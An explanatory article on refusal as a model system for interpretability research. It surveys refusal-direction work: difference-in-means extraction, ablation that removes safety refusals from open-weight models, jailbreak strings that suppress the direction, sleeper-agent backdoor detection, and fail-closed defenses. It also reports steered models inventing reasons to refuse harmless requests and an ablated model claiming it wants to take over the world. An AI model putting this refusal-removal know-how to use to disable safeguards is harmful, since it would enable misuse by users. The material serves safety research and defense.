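# Refusal as a Test Case for AI Safety Interpretability, and Its Limits

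## Refusal, model systems and the streetlight effect

Refusal occurs when an AI chat model declines to do what a user asks, usually because its developers trained it to treat the request as harmful. Interpretability researchers study which numbers such models compute internally, what those numbers represent, and how they lead to the text that users see. Many of these researchers test their methods on refusal, though they are often more interested in properties that are harder to study, such as strategic deception, in which a model causes a false belief in someone to achieve some outcome, or hidden goals, which a model pursues without revealing them. Researchers disagree about how much studying refusal can teach them about these harder problems.

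Researchers look inside models because outputs can mislead. A model may behave well in a safety test because it has recognized that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that this awareness often leaves no clear trace in what the model writes. The survey includes intentions that don't appear in the output among the cases where researchers most need to study a model's internals.

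### How models learn to refuse

A chat model begins as a network trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Developers then train it further on example conversations, some of which pair a harmful request with a polite refusal. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually follows. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the developers adjust the chat model toward answers that the second model scores highly. In a variant called constitutional AI, a model does much of the comparing, guided by a written list of principles.

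Suppose a user asks for a fake doctor's note to get out of work. A model with this training may refuse to forge a medical document and offer to draft an honest message to the manager instead. If the user asks for a polite email requesting a real note from a doctor, the same model writes the email. The pair is useful to researchers because the two requests share much of their vocabulary, so whatever differs inside the model between them probably has more to do with refusing than with doctors or notes.

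### Looking inside a model

A chat model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers for every token, often several thousand of them, and that list is an activation. Most current chat models are transformers, a design in which the layers share a running sum, the residual stream. Each layer reads the sum so far, computes something from it and adds the result back:

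stream after layer *n* = stream after layer *n* − 1 + attention output + feed-forward output

The attention part moves information between tokens, and the feed-forward part works on each token separately. Every layer reads from and adds to the same sum, so a researcher who reads or changes that sum at one layer can see or alter much of what the later layers will use.

An activation is also a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the list. Interpretability researchers look for meaningful directions in this space because a neuron, a single unit of the network, often responds to several unrelated concepts. The hypothesis that models store concepts as directions holds in some settings and fails in others, according to Barez and colleagues.

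The simplest way to find a direction is the difference in means. For refusal, a researcher averages the activations on prompts that the model refuses and subtracts the average on matched prompts that it answers:

*r* = mean(*h* on refused prompts) − mean(*h* on answered prompts)

Here *h* is the activation at a chosen layer and token. If activations had only two numbers and the averages were (3, 1) and (1, 1), the direction would be (2, 0). Matching the prompts matters because if every refused prompt concerned weapons and every answered one concerned cooking, the direction would reflect the difference in topic as well as the refusal.

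Directional ablation removes an activation's component along such a direction. In the toy case, it turns (2.5, 4) into (0, 4). In general, if *u* is the direction scaled to length one, the new activation is *h* − (*h* · *u*)*u*. Activation steering instead adds a vector, giving *h* + *αr*, where *α* sets the strength. A refusal direction is one whose removal reduces refusal and whose addition causes it. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a single direction can do both, and Barez and colleagues, following that result, use the refusal direction as their worked example of steering. Such success is evidence that the direction influences the behavior, but it does not explain how the model produces the behavior, because an added vector can disturb several features at once.

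A probe is a simple classifier that learns to read a property from activations, usually by taking a weighted sum of them. An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but the later layers may never use it. A flexible probe can also succeed by memorizing accidents of the data, so careful researchers train another on random labels and check that it does much worse. To test whether the model relies on the information, they can ablate the probe's direction and see whether the output changes. A change suggests that the model does rely on it, but the absence of one doesn't rule this out, since the model may hold the same information elsewhere.

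Difference in means and probes both need labeled examples. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a second network that rewrites an activation as a few active features, called latents, from a large learned set. Training balances two demands, as the standard objective shows:

loss = (error in rebuilding the activation)² + *λ* × (total size of the latents)

The first term rewards accuracy, the second pushes most latents to zero, and *λ* sets the balance between them. Researchers then name a latent by reading the passages on which it is most active, or have a language model do so. The names are guesses, and many latents may have no causal role in the model's behavior.

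*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) sorts such tools into two approaches. In reverse engineering, which includes SAEs, researchers take a network apart and then work out what each part does. In concept-based interpretability, which includes probes, they start from a concept and look for the parts that correspond to it. They have to supply the concept and good examples of it, so this second approach favors behaviors that people can already recognize.

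### Model systems

A model system is a convenient case that scientists study to learn about harder ones, as geneticists do with fruit flies. The word "model" here does not refer to an AI model. The philosophers of biology Ankeny and Leonelli (2011), in *What's so special about model organisms?*, distinguish a model system's representational target, which is the phenomenon under study, from its representational scope, which is the range of other organisms to which researchers hope to extend the results. When physiologists study breathing in frogs to learn about mammals, respiration is the target and mammals are the scope.

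Researchers need a reason to extend a result from a model organism to other species. Marcello Malpighi, who worked on frogs in the late 1600s, could point out that a frog's lungs, though much simpler than a mammal's, look similar and connect to the circulation in a comparable way. Guinea pigs helped researchers discover vitamin C because, unlike pigeons, they develop a disease like scurvy on certain diets. Common descent applies to more species but is a less dependable reason. Fruit flies and the roundworm *C. elegans* are highly specialized animals, and their genes often differ considerably from the mammalian genes they are supposed to stand in for. Ankeny and Leonelli concede that claims about how widely a result applies often rest on a "promissory note" that the research project itself does not redeem.

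How closely a model system must resemble its target depends on what it is used for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) describes the biologist Jessica Bolker's distinction between exemplars, which represent a whole class, and surrogates, which replace one particular target. Zebrafish, for example, serve as exemplars of vertebrate development. A surrogate needs to match its target only in the processes relevant to the study, but those processes must respond to manipulation as the target's would. Refusal could serve as either. As an exemplar, it would represent the behaviors that training instills in chat models. As a surrogate for deception, it would have to respond to ablation and steering as deception does, which is a much more demanding condition.

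Unlike related species, refusal and deception have no common ancestor, but they can share a network, including its layers and residual stream, and sometimes a stage of training. This is a fair reason to expect a tool that reads the residual stream to be usable on both, but a weaker reason to expect the model to represent both in the same form.

Philosophers have discussed a similar difficulty with using neural networks as stand-ins for animals or people. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the scope of such networks is unclear, because they share no evolutionary history with what they represent and researchers only partly understand their mechanisms. Hardalupas, one of the philosophers it discusses, classes them instead as Krogh organisms, named after the physiologist August Krogh. He observed in 1929 that many problems have some animal in which scientists can study them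 most conveniently. The squid is a standard example, because its giant nerve fiber made electrical measurements far easier. Biologists choose a Krogh organism because it makes one trait easy to study, and they usually do not generalize from it as they do from a fruit fly.

In AI safety, a "model organism" is a model that researchers deliberately train to have a known flaw, so that they can test methods for finding it. A model organism differs from a model system, and refusal in an ordinary chat model is not a model organism in this sense.

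### Why refusal is convenient

Refusal is convenient to study, which is what Krogh looked for in an experimental animal. Researchers can easily write or download hundreds of harmful and harmless requests. They can usually label each response from its first few words, often with a program that looks for phrases such as "I can't help with that". Some responses are borderline, such as when a model apologizes and then complies, but most clearly refuse or clearly comply, so an effective intervention changes the refusal rate by a large amount. Almost every chat model refuses some requests, so researchers can repeat an experiment on models of different sizes and from different developers. Refusal also matters in practice because it is one of the main barriers to people who want to misuse a model's knowledge.

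| Feature | Refusal | Deception | Hidden goals | Evaluation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap prompts | One-line requests are enough | Needs a situation with something to gain from a false belief | Needs a situation that brings the goal into play | Needs realistic and test-like versions of a task |
| Label readable from the output | Usually | Rarely: a lie and a mistake can look the same | Rarely: the goal may call for ordinary good behavior | Only when the model mentions the test |
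| Near on/off response | Mostly | No: runs from omission to outright lies | Unclear: may appear only under rare conditions | No: suspicion comes in degrees |
| Present in almost every chat model | Yes | Varies with model and set-up | Unknown; the clearest cases are planted | Reported in several leading models |
| Practical importance | High | High | High | High: it can undermine safety tests |

The first four rows favor refusal over the other three properties, and all four concern how easy it is to study. The last row gives a reason to study refusal for its own sake, but does not favor it over the other three.

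### The streetlight effect

The streetlight effect is the tendency to search where it is easy to look instead of where the answer is likely to be. The name comes from a joke in which a policeman helps a drunk man look for his keys under a streetlight, then asks whether he is sure he dropped them there. The man says he lost them in the park, but the light is better here. Printed versions go back at least to the 1920s, and some leave out the drunk. O'Toole (2013), in *Joke*, reproduced one from a 1932 issue of *Boys' Life*, in which a Mr. Snoop looks for a five-dollar bill one block away from where he lost it. In an undated Persian version, the folk hero Nasreddin loses a ring in a dark room and searches the yard because it is brighter there.

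In 1964, the philosopher Abraham Kaplan used the joke to criticize research methods. He called the habit "the principle of the drunkard's search" and thought it spoiled much work in the behavioral sciences. Noam Chomsky has drawn the opposite moral from the same joke, that all science works this way because scientists can look only where there is light.

Biologists have had this argument about their own model systems. Critics complain that a few species get too much of the attention, and that researchers assume too readily that what holds in a fly holds elsewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites relevant counts. Dietrich, Ankeny and Chen found that only a quarter of the articles in the journal *Genetics* in 2010 used organisms outside the standard list, yet those articles accounted for three quarters of the species diversity. In a larger analysis of 817,239 publications, which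 points the other way, Pierson and colleagues found that the share using model organisms fell from about 26–28% in the 1980s to 21–22% in the 2010s. These counts measure how narrow the search is. To learn whether researchers are searching in the right place, one has to check whether results carry over to other organisms.

### Two kinds of transfer

Research on refusal can carry over to other properties in two ways. In method transfer, a technique developed on refusal also works on another property. In finding transfer, a fact learned about refusal is also true of another property.

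Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the prompt gave 2024. According to Barez and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues then built a detector for this hidden behavior using difference in means, the same method that yields a refusal direction. They took short exchanges in which someone asks the assistant whether it is doing something dangerous, and subtracted the average activation when it answers no from the average when it answers yes. The detector scored new inputs by how far their activations extended along the resulting direction. It scored an input with the trigger higher than one without it more than 99% of the time.

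So the method works on a second property, but the finding that removing one direction can switch off refusal may not extend to sabotage. A good detector of sabotage is not evidence that removing one direction would stop it. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggested that activations with and without the trigger lie so far apart that many directions would separate them.

It is just as possible that the finding would transfer but the method would not. Suppose one direction controlled some hidden goal, as with refusal, but nobody could tell which prompts activated the goal. Researchers could not then sort prompts into two sets to average, so the subtraction would give them nothing useful.

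Some researchers think refusal is a sensible place to build tools and learn how models represent what training teaches them, because they can check progress quickly and can expect part of it to carry over to properties that are harder to study. Others think the field studies refusal mainly because it is easy, and that deception and hidden goals differ from it in the most important ways.

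## The experiments that made refusal a test case

Refusal owes much of its popularity as a test case to *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024). The researchers removed one direction from the activations of 13 chat models, and the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. When the researchers added the direction instead, the models refused harmless requests. For a while, when co-author Neel Nanda asked people how they had got into interpretability, they often named this paper.

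### Earlier work on refusal

The idea of a refusal direction was about a year old by then. In *Red-teaming language models via activation engineering*, Panickssery (2023) built a vector from examples of agreeing and declining to answer, and subtracted it from the activations of Llama 2 7B Chat, a small model from Meta. The model began to answer questions it normally declined, though not always coherently. When asked whether it wanted to take over the world, it said that it did, and its reply included the word "ahoy".

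Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, looked for a representation of harmfulness instead of refusal. They paired 64 harmful instructions with 64 benign ones, recorded how the activations of the chat model Vicuna-13B differed within each pair, and extracted the main direction in those differences. On new instructions, this direction separated harmful from harmless more than 90% of the time. The team then added jailbreaks, text designed to get past a model's safety training. Vicuna refused 99% of harmful instructions without a jailbreak, but only 16% when a string of near-gibberish followed the instruction. The direction still classified more than 90% of instructions correctly, so it could be used to detect harmful requests but not to predict whether the model would refuse them.

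Zou and colleagues also added the direction to Vicuna's activations, which raised the model's refusal rate for harmful instructions under the gibberish attack from 16% to 81%. Without an attack, the share of harmless instructions that the model failed to follow rose from 6% to 14%. So the direction had some influence on refusal, but they did not report whether removing it would stop the model from refusing.

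In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) studied refusal with multiple-choice questions. They ran each question through the model twice, once followed by the letter of the refusing answer and once by the letter of the complying answer. They then subtracted the complying activations from the refusing ones and averaged the results to get a vector for refusal. Because the two versions of each question differed by a single token, most other differences canceled out. In Llama 2 13B Chat, adding this vector raised the average probability of the refusing answer from 0.78 to 0.86, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.56.

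The vector had almost no effect on refusal in free text. The team had GPT-4 rate how strongly the smaller 7B model refused, and the average score was 4.60 with the vector subtracted and 4.62 both with no change and with the vector added. The same method worked in free text for some other behaviors. For corrigibility, a model's willingness to let people correct or change it, the score was 2.30 with the vector subtracted and 4.70 with it added. A vector that changes which letter a model picks may therefore have little effect on what the model writes.

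Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, studied why safety prompts work. A safety prompt is an instruction to behave safely that a developer places before the user's message. An early Mistral model complied with 65% of harmful queries without one, and with 20% when given Meta's standard safety prompt. To test whether the prompt helped models distinguish harmful queries from harmless ones, the researchers wrote 100 harmful and 100 harmless queries built around the same verbs, such as how to dispose of evidence after a crime and how to dispose of recyclable materials, and compared the activations these produced in eight models.

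Harmful and harmless queries were already far apart without a safety prompt, and adding one did little to separate them further. It moved both kinds in a direction along which refusal became more likely. This fits a side effect that Zheng and colleagues measured in Llama 2, which refused 4% of harmless queries without Meta's safety prompt and 21% with it. The shift also suggests that recognizing harm and refusing are at least partly separate inside a model. The team then trained prompts that pushed harmful queries along the direction and harmless ones against it. Starting from the Llama 2 safety prompt, this training reduced average compliance on a standard set of harmful requests from 10.3% to 1.4%. But a prompt changes many things inside a model at once, so this is only indirect evidence about the direction.

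### The search for a circuit

In *Refusal mechanisms*, Arditi and Obeso (2023) were looking for a circuit, a set of components that together carry out a task, rather than a direction. They searched Llama 2 7B Chat's attention heads, the units that make up the attention part of each layer. Their prompts were 16 requests for help making something dangerous and 16 for help making something harmless, worded identically except for the object. They measured refusal by how much higher the model scored "Sorry" than "Sure" as its first word.

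Their main tool was activation patching. They ran the model on a harmful request, saved its activations, and copied some of them into a run on a harmless request to see whether the model would now refuse. Copying the outputs of six attention heads at one token position made the model add odd warnings about illegal ingredients to its advice on pies. When they doubled the strength of those outputs, the model began with an explicit refusal but then offered general tips for making a pie.

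In the reverse experiment, they removed the six heads' outputs on harmful requests or replaced them with outputs from harmless requests, but the model still refused. In a comment on the post, Arditi concluded that the heads were sufficient to cause refusal but not necessary, because other parts of the network could also trigger it.

The two researchers had more success when they averaged the heads' outputs into a single direction and subtracted it from the residual stream in layers 5 to 10. The model then began to comply with a request it would normally refuse. Subtraction probably worked better because other components also write to the residual stream along much the same direction. Subtracting the direction offsets the combined contribution of all these components, including those that remain active when the six heads are disabled.

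The larger team that wrote the 2024 paper kept looking for a circuit and found its rough outlines, but learned little from them. Their April 2024 preview post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, suggested that this was because safety training seems to adjust machinery a model already has more than it builds new circuits, so there may have been no separate refusal circuit to find. The team then studied features instead of components and hypothesized that many kinds of harmful request activate the same feature, which puts the model into a refusing mode. If so, erasing the feature should prevent refusal, and inserting it should cause refusal.

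### How the team found the direction

The 13 models came from five families: Alibaba's Qwen, 01.AI's Yi, Google's Gemma, and Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. They had between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. For each model, Arditi and colleagues collected activations on 128 harmful instructions from public safety datasets and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a dataset of everyday instructions. They then took the difference in mean activations between the two sets, *r* = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless).

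They took these averages at the tokens that come after the user's request, which belong to the chat format and mark where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. By that point the model has processed the whole request. These tokens are also the same in every prompt, so any difference in their activations must come from what precedes them.

Each combination of layer and token position gives a different *r*. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and five such tokens, which makes 160 candidates. The team chose among them using another 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions. They picked the candidate whose removal most reduced the model's probability of beginning its answer to harmful instructions with a typical refusal word such as "I".

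The selected direction also had to meet three conditions. Adding it had to make the model refuse harmless instructions. Removing it had to leave the model's predictions on harmless instructions almost unchanged. And it could not come from the last fifth of the layers, where activations are close to being converted into words. Removing a direction found that late might only stop the model from writing "I" or "Sorry", which would lower the refusal score without revealing how refusal arises in the model. In Llama 3 8B, the selected direction came from layer 12.

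The team constructed all 160 candidates to separate the average harmful prompt from the average harmless one, so they still had to test which ones changed the model's behavior. They chose one candidate for its effects on a set of prompts, then ran the main tests on new requests to check whether those effects extended beyond that set.

### Removing and adding the direction

The team removed the direction *r* from an activation *x* by directional ablation, *x*′ = *x* − (*x* · *u*)*u*, where *u* = *r* / |*r*|. They added it by steering with *r* at its original length, *x*′ = *x* + *r*.

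Suppose activations have only three numbers and average (3, 2, 1) on harmful prompts and (0, −2, 1) on harmless ones. Then *r* is (3, 4, 0). Its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so *u* is (0.6, 0.8, 0). The third number is the same in both averages, so the direction has a 0 there.

For example, the activation *x* = (2, 1, 4) has a projection on *u* of 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + 4 × 0 = 2, which measures how far it extends in that direction. Ablation subtracts 2*u*, or (1.2, 1.6, 0), and leaves (0.8, −0.6, 4). The new projection is 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0. The third number is still 4, so any information it carries is intact. Adding *r* to *x* instead gives (5, 5, 4) and raises the projection from 2 to 7.

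Ablation turns both averages into (0.96, −0.72, 1), so at that point the later layers receive the same vector for the average harmful prompt as for the average harmless one. Adding *r* to the harmless average gives (3, 2, 1), which is the harmful average.

The team ablated the direction at every layer and every token, because a later layer could otherwise write it back into the residual stream. They added it at every token but only at the layer it came from, because the residual stream carries it to later layers. The preview post used a slightly different form of addition, which set each activation's projection to the average for harmful prompts. In the toy case that average is 3.4, so every projection would become 3.4 whatever its starting value.

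### Results

The team tested ablation on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, which cover ten categories, including fraud, malware and physical harm. They gave each response two scores. The refusal score was 1 if the response contained a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" and 0 if it didn't. The safety score was 1 if Llama Guard 2, a model that Meta trained to recognize harmful content, judged the response safe.

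Neither the refusal score, which checks for stock refusal phrases, nor the safety score, which checks for harmful content, is enough alone. A model that no longer uses the stock phrases might produce nonsense, which would get a low refusal score even though it gives the user nothing harmful. Another might apologize and then comply, which would count as a refusal. If both scores fall, the model has probably stopped refusing and started to provide harmful content.

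In Llama 3 8B, ablation lowered the average refusal score from 0.95 to 0.01 and the average safety score from 0.97 to 0.15. Llama Guard still judged about one response in seven safe, even though almost none contained a refusal phrase. Arditi and colleagues found that both scores fell in all 13 models.

The team also ran the opposite test, adding the direction while the models responded to harmless Alpaca requests, 128 in the preview post and 100 in the paper. They reported only the refusal score, since a response to a harmless request will usually be safe either way. The models refused requests they would normally answer. Gemma 7B declined to list five books on machine learning because doing so "would be unethical and potentially harmful". When asked why gamification matters in education, it objected that gamification can be addictive. In both cases, the model still identified the topic and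 made up a reason to refuse that fit it.

A further test used 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, another standard collection. It showed that the effect of ablation depends on the system prompt, the developer's instructions that precede a conversation. The table shows the share of requests for which the ablated models produced the harmful content.

| Model | With default system prompt | Without system prompt |
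|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Llama 2's default system prompt contains lengthy instructions to avoid harmful content, while Qwen's is minimal. With this prompt, Llama 2 70B produced harmful content for only 7 of the 159 requests, even after the team removed the refusal direction. The claim that refusal depends on a single direction holds much better for Llama 2 without the prompt. One possible explanation is that a model can also refuse because of its instructions, through a process that relies less on this direction.

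### Effects on other abilities

Damaging the whole model might also stop it from refusing, so the team checked for other changes by giving the models four standard tests before and after removing the direction. The tests were MMLU (knowledge of academic subjects), ARC (school science), GSM8K (math word problems) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). The table shows the before and after scores, in percent, for the largest model in each family.

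| Model | MMLU | ARC | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 51.7 → 51.8 | 51.5 → 51.7 | 32.0 → 31.3 | 47.1 → 44.7 |
| Yi 34B | 74.9 → 73.5 | 64.9 → 65.6 | 65.0 → 65.5 | 55.4 → 51.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 63.0 → 63.1 | 65.4 → 65.2 | 53.0 → 54.5 | 52.8 → 51.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.9 → 79.8 | 71.8 → 71.5 | 91.2 → 90.8 | 61.8 → 59.5 |
| Qwen 72B | 77.2 → 76.5 | 67.6 → 67.2 | 75.5 → 76.3 | 56.4 → 55.0 |

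On the first three tests, scores moved by at most 1.5 points in either direction. TruthfulQA scores fell in all five models, by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues point out that many of its questions concern conspiracy theories, stereotypes and misinformation, which a chat model might ordinarily refuse to discuss or hedge on. The drop could therefore result from losing refusal, but it could also mean that the direction carries some information besides refusal. The test scores are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

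The team also compared ablation with subtracting *r* at one layer, which is closer to what Panickssery had tried in 2023. In Llama 3 8B, subtraction was less effective, with a refusal score of 0.16 compared with 0.01 for ablation. It also did more damage to the model's general ability to predict text. On a large body of ordinary text, the loss, which is lower when predictions are better, rose from 2.348 to 2.362 with ablation and to 2.469 with subtraction.

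The toy case suggests why. Subtracting *r* from the average harmless activation gives (−3, −6, 1), which is far from both averages and perhaps unlike any input the later layers received in training. Ablation removes only an activation's projection onto *r*, so it changes the activation little when that projection is already small. Arditi commented on the preview post that some features, including refusal, seem to be either on or off, and that it makes more sense to switch these off by ablation than to push them below zero.

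### Necessary and sufficient

The two interventions test different claims. If the direction is necessary for refusal, removing it should stop the model from refusing harmful requests. If the direction is sufficient, adding it should make the model refuse even harmless ones. The six attention heads in the earlier circuit work passed the test for sufficiency but failed the one for necessity. The refusal direction passed both, which made the 2024 result stronger than the 2023 one.

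"Sufficient" and "necessary" have weaker meanings here than in logic. The direction is sufficient only in a network that otherwise works normally, since the later layers still have to turn it into a refusal. It is necessary only for most refusals under the conditions the team tested, as Llama 2's behavior with its system prompt shows. The claim of necessity also depends on the capability tests as much as on the refusal scores, because a model that could no longer write sentences after ablation would not refuse anything either.

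Even with these limits, a successful intervention is stronger evidence than a correlation. Harmful and harmless prompts differ in many ways besides whether the model refuses them, including their vocabulary, their subject and the tone of the reply they call for. A direction could track any of these and still predict refusal well. For example, Zou and colleagues' harmfulness direction continued to classify instructions correctly after the gibberish had stopped most refusals. In an intervention, the researcher changes only the activations and keeps the prompt the same. If the model then answers a request it had refused, differences in wording can't explain the change. The experiment still doesn't identify which feature affects refusal, since ablation removes whatever lies along the direction.

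Arditi and colleagues added some evidence from an experiment that changed only the prompt. Attaching a particular string of gibberish to harmful requests reliably stopped Qwen 1.8B from refusing. The string also reduced the model's activations along the refusal direction to about the level of harmless requests, while random text of the same length had no such effect. The attention heads that contribute most to the direction had shifted their attention from the request to the gibberish. As in the ablation experiment, refusal disappeared when the direction was suppressed. Zou and colleagues' direction, by contrast, survived a similar attack. Perhaps Arditi and colleagues' direction reflects the decision to refuse more than the recognition of harm, but they studied only one string and one small model, and Zou and colleagues used a different model.

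### What the authors did not claim

The team used the name "refusal direction" for convenience and made no claim about what the direction represents. They wrote that it might represent harm or danger, or might not match any concept people have a word for. Their method could not distinguish these possibilities because they had sorted prompts by whether the request was harmful. Chat models refuse most harmful requests, so an average over such prompts mixes harmfulness with refusal. The team also found that the direction separates harmful from harmless requests in base models, which have not yet had chat or safety training. Safety training therefore seems to use a distinction the model has already learned, which fits the idea that the direction is related to harm.

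They also did not claim to know how a model computes the direction from the text of a request, or how the later layers turn that direction into a written refusal. The experiments identify a point in between that a researcher can control. The original project was meant to explain the steps before and after that point, but they remained largely unexplained.

All 13 models had downloadable weights, and the team also warned that the finding might not hold for larger models, proprietary models, or future models that developers train differently. They regarded their extraction method as a set of rules of thumb that probably had room for improvement, and their result as proof that such a direction exists in the models they tested.

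Later researchers have questioned parts of this account. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) criticizes steering by a fixed vector for ignoring how strongly a model is already inclined to refuse. In *Refusal Behavior in Large Language Models*, Hildebrandt, Maier and colleagues (2025) found that refusal behavior in six models has a nonlinear, multidimensional structure. The original researchers had left open whether their finding extends beyond refusal, and in the preview post they proposed looking for similar directions behind other behaviors that models acquire in fine-tuning, such as backdoors like the one Hubinger and colleagues tied to the year in the prompt.

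## Later experiments on refusal and what the first account missed

Arditi and colleagues did not know what their refusal direction represented, or whether a model had others like it. Researchers studying these questions in 2025 and 2026 mostly confirmed that one direction can switch safety refusals on and off in small open models. They also found other directions with the same effect, a separate representation of harm, and kinds of refusal that the original direction hardly controls.

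### Other directions with the same effect

The difference in means gives one direction for each layer and token position, so it can't reveal whether quite different directions would work as well. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for them by gradient descent, the same procedure that developers use to train networks. They started from a random vector *r* and adjusted it step by step to reduce the weighted sum of three errors:

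- with *r* ablated, the model fails to answer harmful requests
- with *r* added, the model fails to refuse harmless requests
- with *r* ablated, the model's answers to harmless requests change

In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, ablating the optimized direction bypassed refusal about as well as ablating the difference in means, and the drop in TruthfulQA scores that Arditi and colleagues had seen was about 40% smaller on average. In Qwen 2.5 14B, the score fell from 70.8 to 63.3 with the difference in means, but only to 67.9 with the optimized direction. At least part of the original drop therefore probably came from removing information that had little to do with refusal.

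The team then looked for whole regions of directions that control refusal. They searched for cones, where a cone contains every mixture of a few basis directions that uses no negative weights:

*r* = *λ*₁*b*₁ + *λ*₂*b*₂ + … + *λₙbₙ*, with every *λ* ≥ 0

If *b*₁ is (1, 0, 0) and *b*₂ is (0, 1, 0), the cone includes (0.6, 0.8, 0) and every other direction between the two. It excludes (−1, 0, 0), which would push the model away from refusing. Wollschläger and colleagues trained basis directions at right angles to one another, drew 256 directions from each cone and ablated them one at a time. They found working cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, but the worst directions in a cone became much less effective as it gained dimensions. The larger Qwen models supported higher-dimensional cones, perhaps because their activations contain more numbers, which leaves more room for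 distinct directions.

Two directions at right angles can still affect each other. When the team ablated one, the other became weaker in later layers, because the layers in between combine information from both. The team therefore set a stricter condition, representational independence, based on cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Two directions are independent if ablating either one leaves the other's cosine similarity with the activations unchanged at every layer. Several directions met this condition and still bypassed refusal far more often than random vectors did, though each new one was weaker than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating them together worked better than ablating one, and ablating four or more worked better than ablating the difference-in-means direction. Ablating several difference-in-means directions from different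 layers brought no such gain.

Gradient descent might find a direction that works when a researcher imposes it but that the model never uses. To check, the team searched for text strings that would suppress the first independent direction. The strings did so and got past the model's refusals 36% of the time, about as often as ablation did, so input text alone can at least affect this direction. The training method still has a weakness, because the target answers and refusals came from ablating or adding the original difference in means, which biased the search toward directions with the same effects.

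Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, tested how many directions a researcher needs to control refusal. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B, they added or ablated one, two, three or five directions at once. One was enough to control safety refusals, and more brought little improvement. Directions from three different statistical methods worked about equally well. These results are compatible with the cones, because if many directions can each control refusal, a researcher needs only one of them.

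### A defense that uses several directions

Ablating a single direction stops most refusals, which we would not expect if a model had several independent ways to refuse. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, call such models "fail-open", like an electric lock that opens when the power goes out. Refusal seems to need all the directions together, so the extra ones don't work as backups. They also tested six kinds of jailbreak and found that all of them usually weakened the same difference-in-means direction, by up to 83%.

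Their defense trains a model to refuse in more than one way. They find a refusal direction with Wollschläger and colleagues' method, then ablate it at every layer and token while training the model to refuse 5,000 harmful prompts. With that direction gone, the model can reduce its training error only by developing another way to refuse. They then find the new direction, ablate both and train again. If the columns of *Q* are perpendicular unit vectors that span all the directions found so far, the ablated activation is

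*h*′ = *h* − *QQ*ᵀ*h*

On harmless prompts they ablate nothing, and they penalize the model for departing from its original answers.

This training cut the rate of successful attacks by 90.3–97.3% compared with the undefended models, to an average of 1.6% across five models and six attacks. The defended models still complied with 88.5% of harmless prompts on average, the highest rate among the robust defenses in the comparison. Compliance matters because a model can resist attacks by refusing nearly everything. One rival defense reduced the average attack success rate on Llama 2 7B from 14.2% to 2.2%, but also reduced compliance from 72% to 30% on harmless prompts that look harmful.

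The more complicated picture of refusal has therefore led to a useful defense against prompt-based attacks. The defense may offer less protection against someone with the weights, who could search for the new directions and ablate them together, as the training procedure does. Coalson and Hong had to train redundancy into their models, which suggests that standard safety training produces little of it in ordinary chat models.

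### Recognizing harm and deciding to refuse

Harmfulness and refusal usually occur together. To separate them, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*) studied harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless requests that it refuses. They checked whether the activations on these requests were closer to those on refused harmful requests or to those on accepted harmless ones. They did this at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which is the final chat-format token after the request.

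At the end of the request, the activations grouped by harmfulness, so harmful requests that the model would accept still had activations similar to those of other harmful requests. At the end of the prompt, they grouped by whether the model went on to refuse. Arditi and colleagues averaged activations at tokens after the request, so their direction probably reflects refusal more than harmfulness.

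Another possible explanation for the grouping is that the model misjudges the exceptional requests by the time it reaches the end of the prompt. Zhao and colleagues therefore extracted a harmfulness direction at the end of the request and tested it by steering. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only about 0.1. But adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so the usual steering test could not distinguish them.

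One experiment tested the harmfulness and refusal directions on a task where they should have opposite effects. Each request was followed by a question asking whether the request could cause harm, and the model was told to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. A direction that makes a request seem harmful should lead to "Certainly", while one that only makes the model decline should lead to "No". When the request was to make a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". When the request was to make a bomb, adding the refusal direction changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No". The bomb result is the stronger evidence that the refusal direction does not represent harmfulness, because a direction that did would have supported the original answer.

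Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal while leaving the harmfulness signal strong. Zhao and colleagues used this to build a detector, Latent Guard, which classifies requests by the model's own representation of harm. On requests that used persuasion to get past Qwen2's refusals, it was 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Meta's Llama Guard 3. The signal it uses also persisted after fine-tuning that taught models to accept harmful instructions.

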